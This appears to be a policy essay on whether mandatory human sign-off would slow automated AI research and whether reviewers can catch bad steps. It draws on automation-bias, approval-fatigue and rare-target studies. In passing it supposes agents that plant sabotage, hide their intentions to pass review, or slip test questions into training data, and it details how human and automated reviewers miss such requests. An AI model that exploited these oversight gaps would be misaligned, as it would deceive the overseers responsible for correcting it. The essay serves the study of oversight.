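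The approver's working hours also matter, because agents submit requests at night and at weekends. If requests arrive evenly around the clock and the approver works from nine to five on weekdays, a request waits about 15 hours on average before she can look at it. In the example with the ten-minute approval, the lab would complete five cycles a week instead of nearly eight. It could fix this by employing reviewers in shifts, which would be cheap for a few important approvals and expensive for thousands of minor ones.

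Labs' current response times to suspicious activity vary widely. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a person began reviewing an alert three minutes after the monitoring system raised it, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours. Anthropic's reviews of flagged activity "almost always happen within a week" (quoted by Pistillo and colleagues). A week-long review is tolerable when work continues in the meantime, but if each step had to wait for one, the review would be the longest part of most research cycles.

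### Other work during the wait

A lab that is waiting for one approval can work on something else. Gustafson made a similar objection to Amdahl's law, which assumes a job of fixed size. He argued that in practice people given a more powerful computer take on bigger problems. He and his colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories ran three scientific programs on a machine with 1,024 processors. The parts that had to run in sequence took between 0.4% and 0.8% of the time, which by Amdahl's formula would limit the speedup to about 110 to 200. They measured speedups of more than 1,000, because they had enlarged the problems to suit the machine and the sequential parts had not grown with them.

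A research lab can do much the same by rotating its agents among projects. In the example, agents work for 0.9 days and then wait two days for approval. With three or four projects, they need never be idle, and the lab does as much work in a month as it would without review, though each project still takes 2.9 days per cycle. However, the reviewer now gets three or four times as many requests, and unless the lab hires more reviewers, her growing queue will soon cancel the gain.

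Anthropic has reported that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input. If people always answered at once, each session would finish five times as fast, but Anthropic's research would not necessarily speed up as much, because an engineer with five sessions open can leave four waiting while she deals with the other. Much of the waiting is also probably for instructions rather than approval.

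Parallel work does least to offset approval delays when each step needs the result of the one before. If five successive generations of a model each wait two days for approval, the waits add ten days, because each generation helps build the next. Fifty unrelated improvements to training code could all wait during the same two days. Recursive self-improvement is a sequence of dependent steps, so approvals between generations would delay it more than the same number of approvals spread over separate projects.

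### When computing power sets the pace

Approval also adds no delay if the work would have had to wait for chips anyway. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine each employee replaced by 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much labour. The researchers guessed that AI progress would be two to 20 times faster. Most named the time that experiments take to run as the main limit, and one said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for computing power. The sample is small and probably unrepresentative, since all five came from the interviewers' own professional networks, and the interviews took place in March 2024, before agents could do much research.

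If an experiment has to wait a week for chips, an approval that takes three days adds no delay, as long as the lab requests it when the experiment joins the queue.

Economists describe the relation between labour and computing power with a formula in which a number, ρ, sets how easily one can replace the other. With equal weights on the two, it reads:

pace = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

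When ρ is below zero, each input limits what the other can achieve. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a ρ of −0.2, at which even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make progress only about 30 times faster if computing power stayed fixed. With equal weights on the two inputs, the exact ceiling is 2⁵, or 32. Multiplying labour by 900 then makes progress about ten times faster, which is in the middle of the range that the interviewees guessed.

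The formula also implies that approvals may slow research only a little if they keep agents idle. If waiting for sign-off halved the agents' working time, the lab would have 450 times as much labour as today instead of 900, and the pace of research would fall from about ten times today's to about nine. This holds only if the chips for experiments stay busy. A rule that delayed the experiments themselves, with nothing else ready to run, would leave the chips idle and slow research much more, because chips are the scarcer input.

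Researchers do not agree on the value of ρ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily labour and computing power replace each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, the two were substitutes, so a lab short of chips could make up for it with more researchers. Their second model accounted for the growing size of the most advanced AI models, which means a realistic experiment needs more computing power every year. In that model, labour and computing power were complements, so a shortage of either would hold back progress. The same data support both results, depending on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones.

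Work from autumn 2026 has not settled the matter. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a review of the research, still calls the evidence on computing power "mixed". *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour replaces human labour but leaves out computing power for experiments, though it notes that this could be a bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) allows for four separate shortages: human labour, chips for experiments, chips for running agents and chips for training. In that model, adding more agents brings smaller and smaller gains if people still have to do some part of the research, as they would if approval were mandatory.

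The disagreement matters for a sign-off rule because those who expect the fastest progress should also expect sign-off to cause the most delay. If chips are the main limit, approvals can often fit into time that the lab would have lost anyway, so even a fairly slow review adds little delay. If AI labour can make up for a shortage of chips, research can go much faster, and people are more likely to hold it back.

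### Every change or a few large steps

How much a rule slows research depends mainly on how many steps it covers. Suppose a lab takes 180 days to develop a new model, and the law requires six approvals, such as for the training data, the start of the main training run and the first internal use of the finished model. If each approval takes three days and all other work stops during each one, they add 18 days, or 10%. In practice they would add less, because some work can continue and because, as Pistillo and colleagues found from public sources, people at the labs already make the most consequential go/no-go decisions.

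The difference in staff time is larger still. If ten people spent all three days on each of the six approvals, the lab would use 180 person-days per model. Reviewing 10,000 changes a day for half an hour each would take more than 110,000 person-days over the same period.

But each large approval would then cover a great deal of unread work. At 10,000 changes a day, about 300,000 would accumulate in the month between approvals. Ten people with three days could look closely at a few hundred of them. They would do better to examine the most important experiments and test results. They would catch sabotage in the code only if they happened to pick the right file or an automatic check pointed them to it.

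The 10% figure also assumes that a model takes 180 days to develop. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, treat months-long training runs as one of two main obstacles to very rapid progress, the other being the fixed supply of chips. They think labs may get around both, since better algorithms have repeatedly reduced the computing power that training and experiments need. If development sped up by as much as Forethought's interviewees guessed and the approvals still took three days each, the same rule would have a very different effect:

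| Speed of development | Days per model without approvals | Days with six three-day approvals | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 180 | 198 | 10% |
| 2 times faster | 90 | 108 | 20% |
| 10 times faster | 18 | 36 | 100% |
| 20 times faster | 9 | 27 | 200% |

However fast the research became, a new model could appear at most once every 18 days. A rule that barely slows research when Congress passes it could become the main limit on the speed of AI development within a few years, but only if reviewers kept taking three days. By then, labs would have a strong reason to get the same signatures in an hour.

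## Do reviewers defer to the machine they are checking?

A reviewer who takes her full three days can still approve a bad step if she trusts the agents' account of it more than her own reading. Psychologists have studied this tendency, called automation bias, since the 1990s, first in cockpits and later in hospitals. It leads to two kinds of error. A person makes an error of commission when she follows a machine's wrong advice, for instance by approving a training run because an agent wrongly reports that the data contain no test questions. She makes an error of omission when she misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. The manager who rejects the three bad changes an automated reviewer flags but never looks for the other six makes six errors of omission.

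To catch a false statement, an approver has to check what the agents told her, but to catch an omission, she has to look for things nobody mentioned, which takes longer and has no obvious stopping point.

### Students in a flight simulator

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the founding experiment in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 students each completed eight short simulated flights. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed buttons as they passed points on a map, and watched a set of gauges. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six.

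Students who had the aid missed 41% of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3%. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six wrong instructions.

These students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94%. Their doubts evidently did not make them check it in particular cases. The students who felt most strongly that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made the most errors.

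Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it, because the aid helped with the other 88. Similarly, automatic checks could improve an AI lab's work overall while making its reviewers much worse at catching what the checks miss.

Skitka's second experiment tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Some of these remedies resemble what a sign-off law might require. Telling students they must verify every instruction made no significant difference compared with telling them they could. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction did not help, and neither did adding a second crew member, who shared the monitoring but also had multiplication problems to solve. Only explaining the two kinds of error in advance helped. Students who had this training followed an average of 2.6 of six wrong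 instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

If AI researchers behaved like these students, a law that required approvers to verify each request, or required a second signature, would achieve little. But the students were working for course credit with only seconds to respond, so their behavior is weak evidence of how a senior researcher with three days to respond would act. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the wider evidence in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training and instructions cannot prevent it. This fits Skitka's result that even students who had learned about the errors followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

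### Answering for the decision

Unlike an instruction to verify, a signature makes somebody answerable for the decision. In a follow-up in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar result with 52 students who had to tell friend from enemy in simulated combat. Students whose decision aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students held accountable.

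The evidence from professionals is weaker. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested experienced pilots in airline-style cockpits, making the pilots accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors. But the researchers compared these pilots with the others afterwards, so the result may only mean that careful pilots tend to feel accountable.

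Bodkin and colleagues propose audits in which researchers explain their work to an independent examiner without help from AI, and they expect the prospect of an audit to make people check more. The pilots' results suggest that this effect will depend on whether researchers take the audits seriously. A signatory who expects hard questions about the training data has a reason to read about it. If her manager only asks why approvals take so long, she will probably feel accountable for speed.

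### Radiologists and a simulated AI

Mammography is a closer comparison because the reviewers are professionals doing their usual work. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

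| Radiologists' experience | Number of readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). They resisted the wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the inexperienced readers but still got more than half of those cases wrong. The group had only five members, so its exact error rate is uncertain.

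The experiment had no condition in which the radiologists read without suggestions. Correct suggestions presumably helped them, so part of each gap reflects the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, calls the results the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias but warns against applying them to ordinary practice, because the AI was simulated. Its suggestions were also wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. The radiologists could therefore have done better than they would in practice, since seeing a wrong suggestion in nearly one case out of three gave them many chances to become suspicious. A reviewer of AI research might see hundreds of sound requests before a bad one.

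### Doctors checking language models

Language models give advice in fluent prose with reasons attached, which might make their errors harder to spot than a wrong category on a screen. The most direct test is a randomised trial conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. Half could consult genuine recommendations from ChatGPT, and the other half could consult recommendations with errors that the researchers had planted in three of the six cases.

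Doctors given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and doctors given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. For the single most likely diagnosis, it was 18 points.

These averages understate the gap between the groups on the cases with flawed advice. If the three sound recommendations were equally useful to both groups, the whole gap came from the three flawed ones, and on those cases it was about twice as large, at 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the top diagnosis. Participants could choose whether to use ChatGPT, and only about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. The doctors also had conventional references and an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, far longer than many code reviews take. The trial had no group without AI, so we can't tell whether the doctors with flawed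 advice did worse than they would have done alone.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied a model's own errors. They built a system called CORA, which answers questions about skin disease and cites sources. Each of 46 physicians first answered 16 questions unaided, then saw CORA's answer and citations, judged whether the citations supported the answer, and could revise their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Seeing CORA's answers led them to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones.

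The citations strongly influenced when physicians deferred to CORA. In 48 cases, the physician was right and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the citations supported CORA's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 cases where they thought at least one did.

This is a worrying result for sign-off, because an agent that requests approval will normally attach evidence such as charts, logs and test results. Good evidence should help a reviewer, as it did here. Physicians who started with a wrong answer were much more likely to accept CORA's correct one if they thought a citation supported it. But the same kind of evidence could also lead a reviewer to drop a sound objection. The result is also worrying because every physician had written down an answer before seeing CORA's, which *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes is a well-known remedy for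 over-reliance.

The numbers are small, though, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign the supportive citations at random. A physician already convinced by CORA's answer may have read the citations more generously, in which case the citations did not change her mind.

Other experiments with experts give figures that look much lower, partly because researchers count different things. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the proportion of tumour cells in tissue samples. They dropped a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, with or without time pressure. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right. By the same measure, Chanda and colleagues' physicians wrongly gave way in about 2% of decisions, but they did so in a third of the cases where they were initially right and CORA was wrong. The one-third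 figure is more useful for estimating a screening effect, which depends on what reviewers do with bad requests.

In the tumour study, the advice also did more harm than good. After seeing it, the experts reversed their judgement 67 times, and only 29 of those changes were from wrong to right.

Expertise and selection seem to help reviewers resist wrong AI advice. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the odds of following such advice on an identification task were about 60% lower for participants from West Point, the US military academy, than for members of the public. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found an even larger advantage for better-trained radiology residents, though with few participants.

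The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when each correction took extra work. A sign-off system in which approval takes one click and refusal takes a written explanation would give reviewers the same reason to approve.

### Programmers

Programmers resemble the reviewers in an AI lab more closely than doctors do, but the evidence about them comes mostly from surveys and company records, which cannot show how many planted errors they would catch. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 developers who use AI, only 25% said they read every line of AI-written code thoroughly before running it. All but one had accepted AI code that was later found to have a subtle bug, and those who read more carefully reported fewer such cases. This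 is less alarming than it sounds, because human code contains subtle bugs too. The reading habits are more informative, because a developer who runs code before reading all of it is relying on its failures to be visible.

One company's records are more reassuring. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) compared what developers did after merging AI-written pull requests with what the same developers did after merging others. They submitted a bug fix within a week 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-written changes, but they also submitted new features 4.8 points more often, which suggests that they were busier. After adjusting for this, the analysis found no significant excess of fixes, although the data did not show whether a given fix repaired the earlier change. The analysis would also miss any fault that nobody noticed within two weeks, such as well-hidden sabotage.

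### Loss of skill

Reviewers may also become less able to check the machine as they rely on it more. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem as an "irony of automation". Operators of an automated plant must take over when something goes wrong, but they get little practice and lose track of what the machine is doing because it handles the ordinary work. As the machine improves, they become less prepared for the rare failures that still need them.

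Shen and Tamkin tested part of this idea in 2026. As *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) recounts, they randomly assigned 52 software developers to learn a new programming library (a collection of ready-made code) with or without AI help, then tested them all without AI. Those who had used AI scored 17% lower and had not finished the learning task significantly faster. Developers who had handed the work over to the AI scored lowest. The lost abilities included reading code and finding bugs, which a code reviewer needs to do.

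The experiment shows how people can fail to acquire a skill, not how they lose one they have used for years. A senior researcher who trained models by hand for a decade will not forget it all in a few months of managing agents. But her successors may never learn it, and her own knowledge will become dated if agents do all the new work, because AI methods change quickly. Some evidence suggests that experienced people lose skill too. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) mentions studies in which endoscopists' own proficiency fell after they worked with AI-assisted colonoscopy.

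Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's point to the people who supervise AI agents, arguing in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer". To judge an agent's request properly, supervisors have to keep in mind its goal, its plan, what it has done so far and what could go wrong next. When the agent rarely needs correcting, they do this less, and their skill and their knowledge of the current task both fade. They then rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct because it passes its tests. Developers can also use people's responses to train later systems, so careless approvals may make later agents more likely to produce careless work.

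Each step of the argument is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues' position paper relies on other people's research and includes no new experiment. Much of the research it cites concerns people who used AI to write or learn something, and few of those people had the job of approving an agent's work over many months. Shen and Tamkin's results also suggest that the damage depends on how people use AI, because the developers who delegated most did worst.

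Some researchers in AI labs already describe the habits that Mitchell and colleagues worry about. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote that he "barely look[s] at raw code anymore" and that researchers increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world". A colleague who posts as roon recalled that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Two people's remarks can't establish what is normal at OpenAI, but if they are typical, a law that introduced sign-off in 2027 would assign code review to people who had already largely stopped reading code.

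### The case against oversight laws

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that relied on a person to oversee an algorithm's decisions. Drawing on evidence of automation bias, he argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies therefore make things worse by legitimising the algorithms. An agency can adopt a flawed system, cite the human overseer as a safeguard, and let that person take the blame when something goes wrong. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight would work, before they could rely on that oversight.

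In *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) think that general-purpose models have weakened human oversight further. A police force can measure a face-matching system's error rate because everyone agrees on what a correct match is. A language model's summary of intelligence can mislead by leaving something out even when every sentence is true, and the overseer has no agreed standard to check it against. The model's explanations may also be persuasive without being the real reasons for its answer. Relins and Birks recommend that police stop using such models in operations until there is adequate evidence about them.

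Green's objection applies to AI research only in part. A city might decide not to buy an algorithm if it could not appoint a human to oversee it, so requiring oversight can lead the city to use the algorithm. AI labs are already automating their research without a law to legitimize it. A sign-off rule would have the effect Green feared mainly if legislators passed it instead of something stricter, such as Khanna's proposed ban or a cap on computing power. The rule could also let a company shift blame to the engineer who signed off when a training run goes badly wrong, even if she had an hour to review a month of work by thousands of agents.

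His demand for evidence is easier to apply to AI research. A lab could plant faults in a sample of requests and count how many its approvers found, much as the trial in Pakistan did with doctors. A legislature that required sign-off without such tests would be assuming that AI researchers do much better than the doctors did.

### When deferring makes sense

Deferring to a machine can be the right choice when it is more accurate than the person checking it, because her corrections can make the results worse. An essay in the medical journal JAMA by Emanuel and three co-authors, reported by Medical Economics, cites a 2024 analysis of 106 experiments that combined people with AI. Working together improved results when people alone did better than the AI, but adding a person made results significantly worse when the AI alone did better. Two of the essay's authors have financial interests in medical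 AI, but they did not run the experiments. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed more accurately with AI than with conventional resources, but did not clearly beat the AI alone.

A reasonable reviewer might defer to the machine because most of her objections can be wrong even when her judgment is usually right. Suppose agents submit 1,000 steps, of which 50 are bad, and a reviewer who judges each one independently is right 80% of the time. She objects to 40 of the bad steps and 190 of the good ones, so more than four-fifths of her objections are wrong. If she only wants to be right as often as possible, she should approve everything, which makes her right 95% of the time but catches none of the bad steps.

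Whether she should approve everything depends on how much harm the mistakes do. Acting on all her objections stops 190 good steps to stop 40 bad ones, so it is worth doing if a bad step does more than about five times as much harm as stopping a good one. That is probably not true of a small experiment that would waste a few hours of computing, but it almost certainly is true of a training run that could give the next model hidden goals. It therefore makes sense for her to defer to agents on thousands of minor steps and act on her objections to the few with serious consequences.

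Better agents strengthen the case for deferring. If only five steps in 1,000 are bad, the same reviewer, with her 80% accuracy, objects to four of them and to 199 good ones. A bad step then has to do about 50 times as much harm as blocking a good one before her objections are worth acting on. Managers who watch the average quality of the work would see her as an obstacle. But her accuracy and the agents' average record are poor guides to deliberate sabotage, because an agent would plan it to get past her.

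### AI researchers as reviewers

The doctors in these trials worked from written questions and could not order another test, but an AI researcher who doubts an agent's result can rerun the experiment, search the training data for test questions, or ask a different model to look for faults. An objection can then lead to a check instead of an immediate refusal. If each check takes an hour, the reviewer in the example can investigate all 230 of her objections and stop 40 bad steps without blocking 190 good ones. The checks would add to the delay effect, but probably far less than refusing all 230 steps would.

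Human review works best when checking is much easier than doing the work. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but reduce it when a person can verify the output more easily than she could do the task alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises research that found people defer more as verification becomes harder. Much of AI research is easier to verify than to do. If an agent says that a change makes training 10% faster, somebody can run the training with and without the change and compare the times.

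Automatic tests can miss problems. Relins and Birks cite a 2025 study by Rein, which found that code written by AI models often passed its tests but was still unfit for use. Some questions have no automatic test, including whether a new set of practice problems will teach a model to deceive its graders, or whether an agent has left the most worrying experiment out of its report. A researcher would have to judge these herself, and as agents become better researchers than their supervisors, she will have less reason to trust her own judgement over the agents'.

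## Do approval rates rise with time, and what does a high rate show?

If reviewers come to trust agents' judgement over their own, their approval rates should rise over time. The best records of this come from users of coding agents, because these agents ask permission before actions such as running a command or changing a file. These actions are far smaller than starting a training run, but the user must decide whether to approve or refuse them, as an approver in an AI lab would, and may do so hundreds of times a day.

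Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic thinks that as users gain experience, they move from approving each step to letting Claude work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

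This is probably true of many users, but it doesn't show that they catch as many problems as before. A person can interrupt only if she is watching and the problem is visible. Users most often interrupted to give Claude missing technical context or a correction, and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. An agent that quietly copied test questions into its training data would give them neither reason to interrupt. The rise from 20% to 40% may also overstate how much individuals changed, since people who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start.

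A sign-off rule that covered every action would forbid automatic approval, so these users would have to go back to answering prompts.

### Approval fatigue

Users approve nearly all the prompts they answer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* puts the share accepted at 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts it at 97%. Anthropic may have measured the two figures differently, so they are weak evidence of a rise. The company blames approval fatigue, in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. Mitchell and colleagues point out that every prompt also interrupts the user's own work.

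Some users also say they have become less careful. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115 more. One interviewee complained that reading requests defeats the purpose of a faster tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the 107 survey respondents who answered questions about permissions, just under half said they read requests carefully, and about a fifth said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share who became less careful is probably higher, because people don't always notice their own carelessness and may not like to admit it.

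Anthropic also measured how often people miss dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more other prompts. An automated checker, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

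Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing the prompts with auto mode, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were working in a test environment with no code of their own to protect, and people guarding their own projects would presumably do better. If people who click quickly got through more prompts before the dangerous one appeared, part of the fall from 17% to 5% reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue. But even if careful engineers caught four times as many dangerous commands as these testers, they would still miss almost half.

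Rubber-stamped prompts also take time. Anthropic reports that, among business customers, people who used auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests than those who didn't. The auto mode users may have been more productive anyway, but some of the difference probably comes from not having to stop and click. If so, the prompts, like the Friday committee, delayed the work and screened out little.

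Review fails partly because reviewers get tired and partly because many prompts are hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt lacked information the user needed. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

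A browser game produced similar results. Wauters (2026, *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*) analysed 409,000 decisions by players who had to approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. Players missed only 11.7% of obviously destructive commands, such as one that deletes every file on the computer. But 64.7% approved a command with a familiar name that ran a script sending data to an outside server, even though the script was visible in the log just above the prompt. Players also blocked many harmless commands, including 45% of requests to delete old build files.

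Asking for approval less often did not work as a remedy for fatigue in Yan's (2026) experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action individually. Another first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something, choosing to allow them, forbid them or be asked each time.

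The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11. But people mostly chose to be asked, and when asked, they approved 67% of the excessive actions, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. The comparison is not exact, because people who had forbidden a kind of action never saw prompts for it. Some excessive actions were also harmless. Nearly everybody approved phoning the airport to confirm a flight, for example. Even so, the people who saw fewer prompts didn't examine them more strictly.

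Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than others, possibly because heavy users both hear of more incidents and face more prompts. An AI lab that reviews code carefully could therefore still be careless about what its agents do while writing it, such as reading passwords or deleting logs, and these actions may leave no trace in the pull request.

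People seem to engage more with larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Users probably reject many of these plans because they changed their minds, not because they found a fault, but they usually have to read some of a plan to reject it. This favours a rule with a few large approval points over one that covers every action.

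### Three reasons for a rising rate

If a lab's approval rate rises over a year, the agents' work may have improved, or the reviewers may have come to trust the agents more or be paying less attention. Trust and inattention both reduce scrutiny, but a reviewer who trusts an agent has decided to be less strict because of its record, and she can still be strict when the stakes are high. Her attention fades as she reviews more requests in a day, and she may not notice.

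A lab cannot tell from the approval rate which of these has happened. If bad requests fall from 10% to 2%, a perfect reviewer's approval rate rises from 90% to 98%, while a reviewer who approves everything without reading it stays at 100%. Real reviewers are somewhere in between, and the same rise can have very different causes. The table starts with a reviewer who handles 1,000 requests a month, 100 of them bad. She refuses 80 of the bad ones and, by mistake, 20 good ones.

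| | Bad requests | Bad requests refused | Good requests refused | Approval rate | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 80 | 20 | 90% | 20 |
| A year later, if the work improves | 25 | 20 | 20 | 96% | 5 |
| A year later, if she refuses only when certain | 100 | 40 | 0 | 96% | 60 |
| A year later, if she barely reads the requests | 100 | 20 | 20 | 96% | 80 |

In all three cases, the approval rate rises from 90% to 96%. The number of bad requests approved falls by three-quarters in the first case and quadruples in the last.

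The best independent evidence of a rising rate comes from open-source software. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests, over about seven months. They divided each person's reviews into ten equal stages. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first stage to 42.4% in the last, while the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The approval rates are so low because many reviews only leave comments. About half of the reviewers became more approving, and 28% became less so.

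Yu and colleagues consider the same three kinds of explanation, though they give more weight to workload, and they favour fading attention. By the end, reviewers left 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code, even though the pull requests had not become smaller. Those whose approval rates rose most tended to cut their comments most. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so the reviewers had not become more lenient with everybody. A reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, which counts against the idea that all the agents were steadily getting better.

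However, the fall in comments is weaker evidence than it looks, because even a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve more and comment less if the agents' code improved. All of the main agents received updates during the period, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that, without a direct measure of code quality, they can't rule out better code as the explanation. Chen and Stratton's finding that a larger share of code updates needed revision after firms adopted agents also gives some reason for doubt, although they did not follow individual reviewers.

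A reviewer with a very high approval rate can still screen well. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at OpenAI in which one AI agent decides whether another may act outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it normally works. The reviewing agent approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had also approved, because nearly all of them were fine. It refused 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far, for instance by weakening security settings.

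Artificial cases may be easier than real ones, though. Anthropic's similar checker missed 5.7% of artificial attempts to steal data but 17% of the real cases in which Claude had overstepped, a sample of only 52. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that their system does not protect against a model that hides its intentions, since such a model could make its request look harmless.

If dangerous requests are rare enough, you can learn almost nothing from the approval rate about how well a reviewer catches them. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who catches every dangerous request will have an approval rate only a tenth of a percentage point lower than one who catches none. A slight difference in how often the two reviewers refuse safe requests could hide that gap.

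### When bad requests become rare

People also get worse at finding things as those things become rarer. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport screeners look for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and become more willing to decide that nothing is there.

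Fleck and Mitroff (2007) questioned this in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. They thought that people who answer "no" repeatedly start to press the button before they have finished looking, and often notice the mistake at once. When the researchers let people correct their previous answer, most of the extra misses disappeared. But in 2009 Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe found that in harder searches, closer to real baggage screening, people still missed many rare targets even when they could correct themselves.

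The effect also appears among professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*) slipped test mammograms into the ordinary work of a breast-screening service, where very few women have cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers there, but 12% when they read the same cases in a set where half of the women had cancer.

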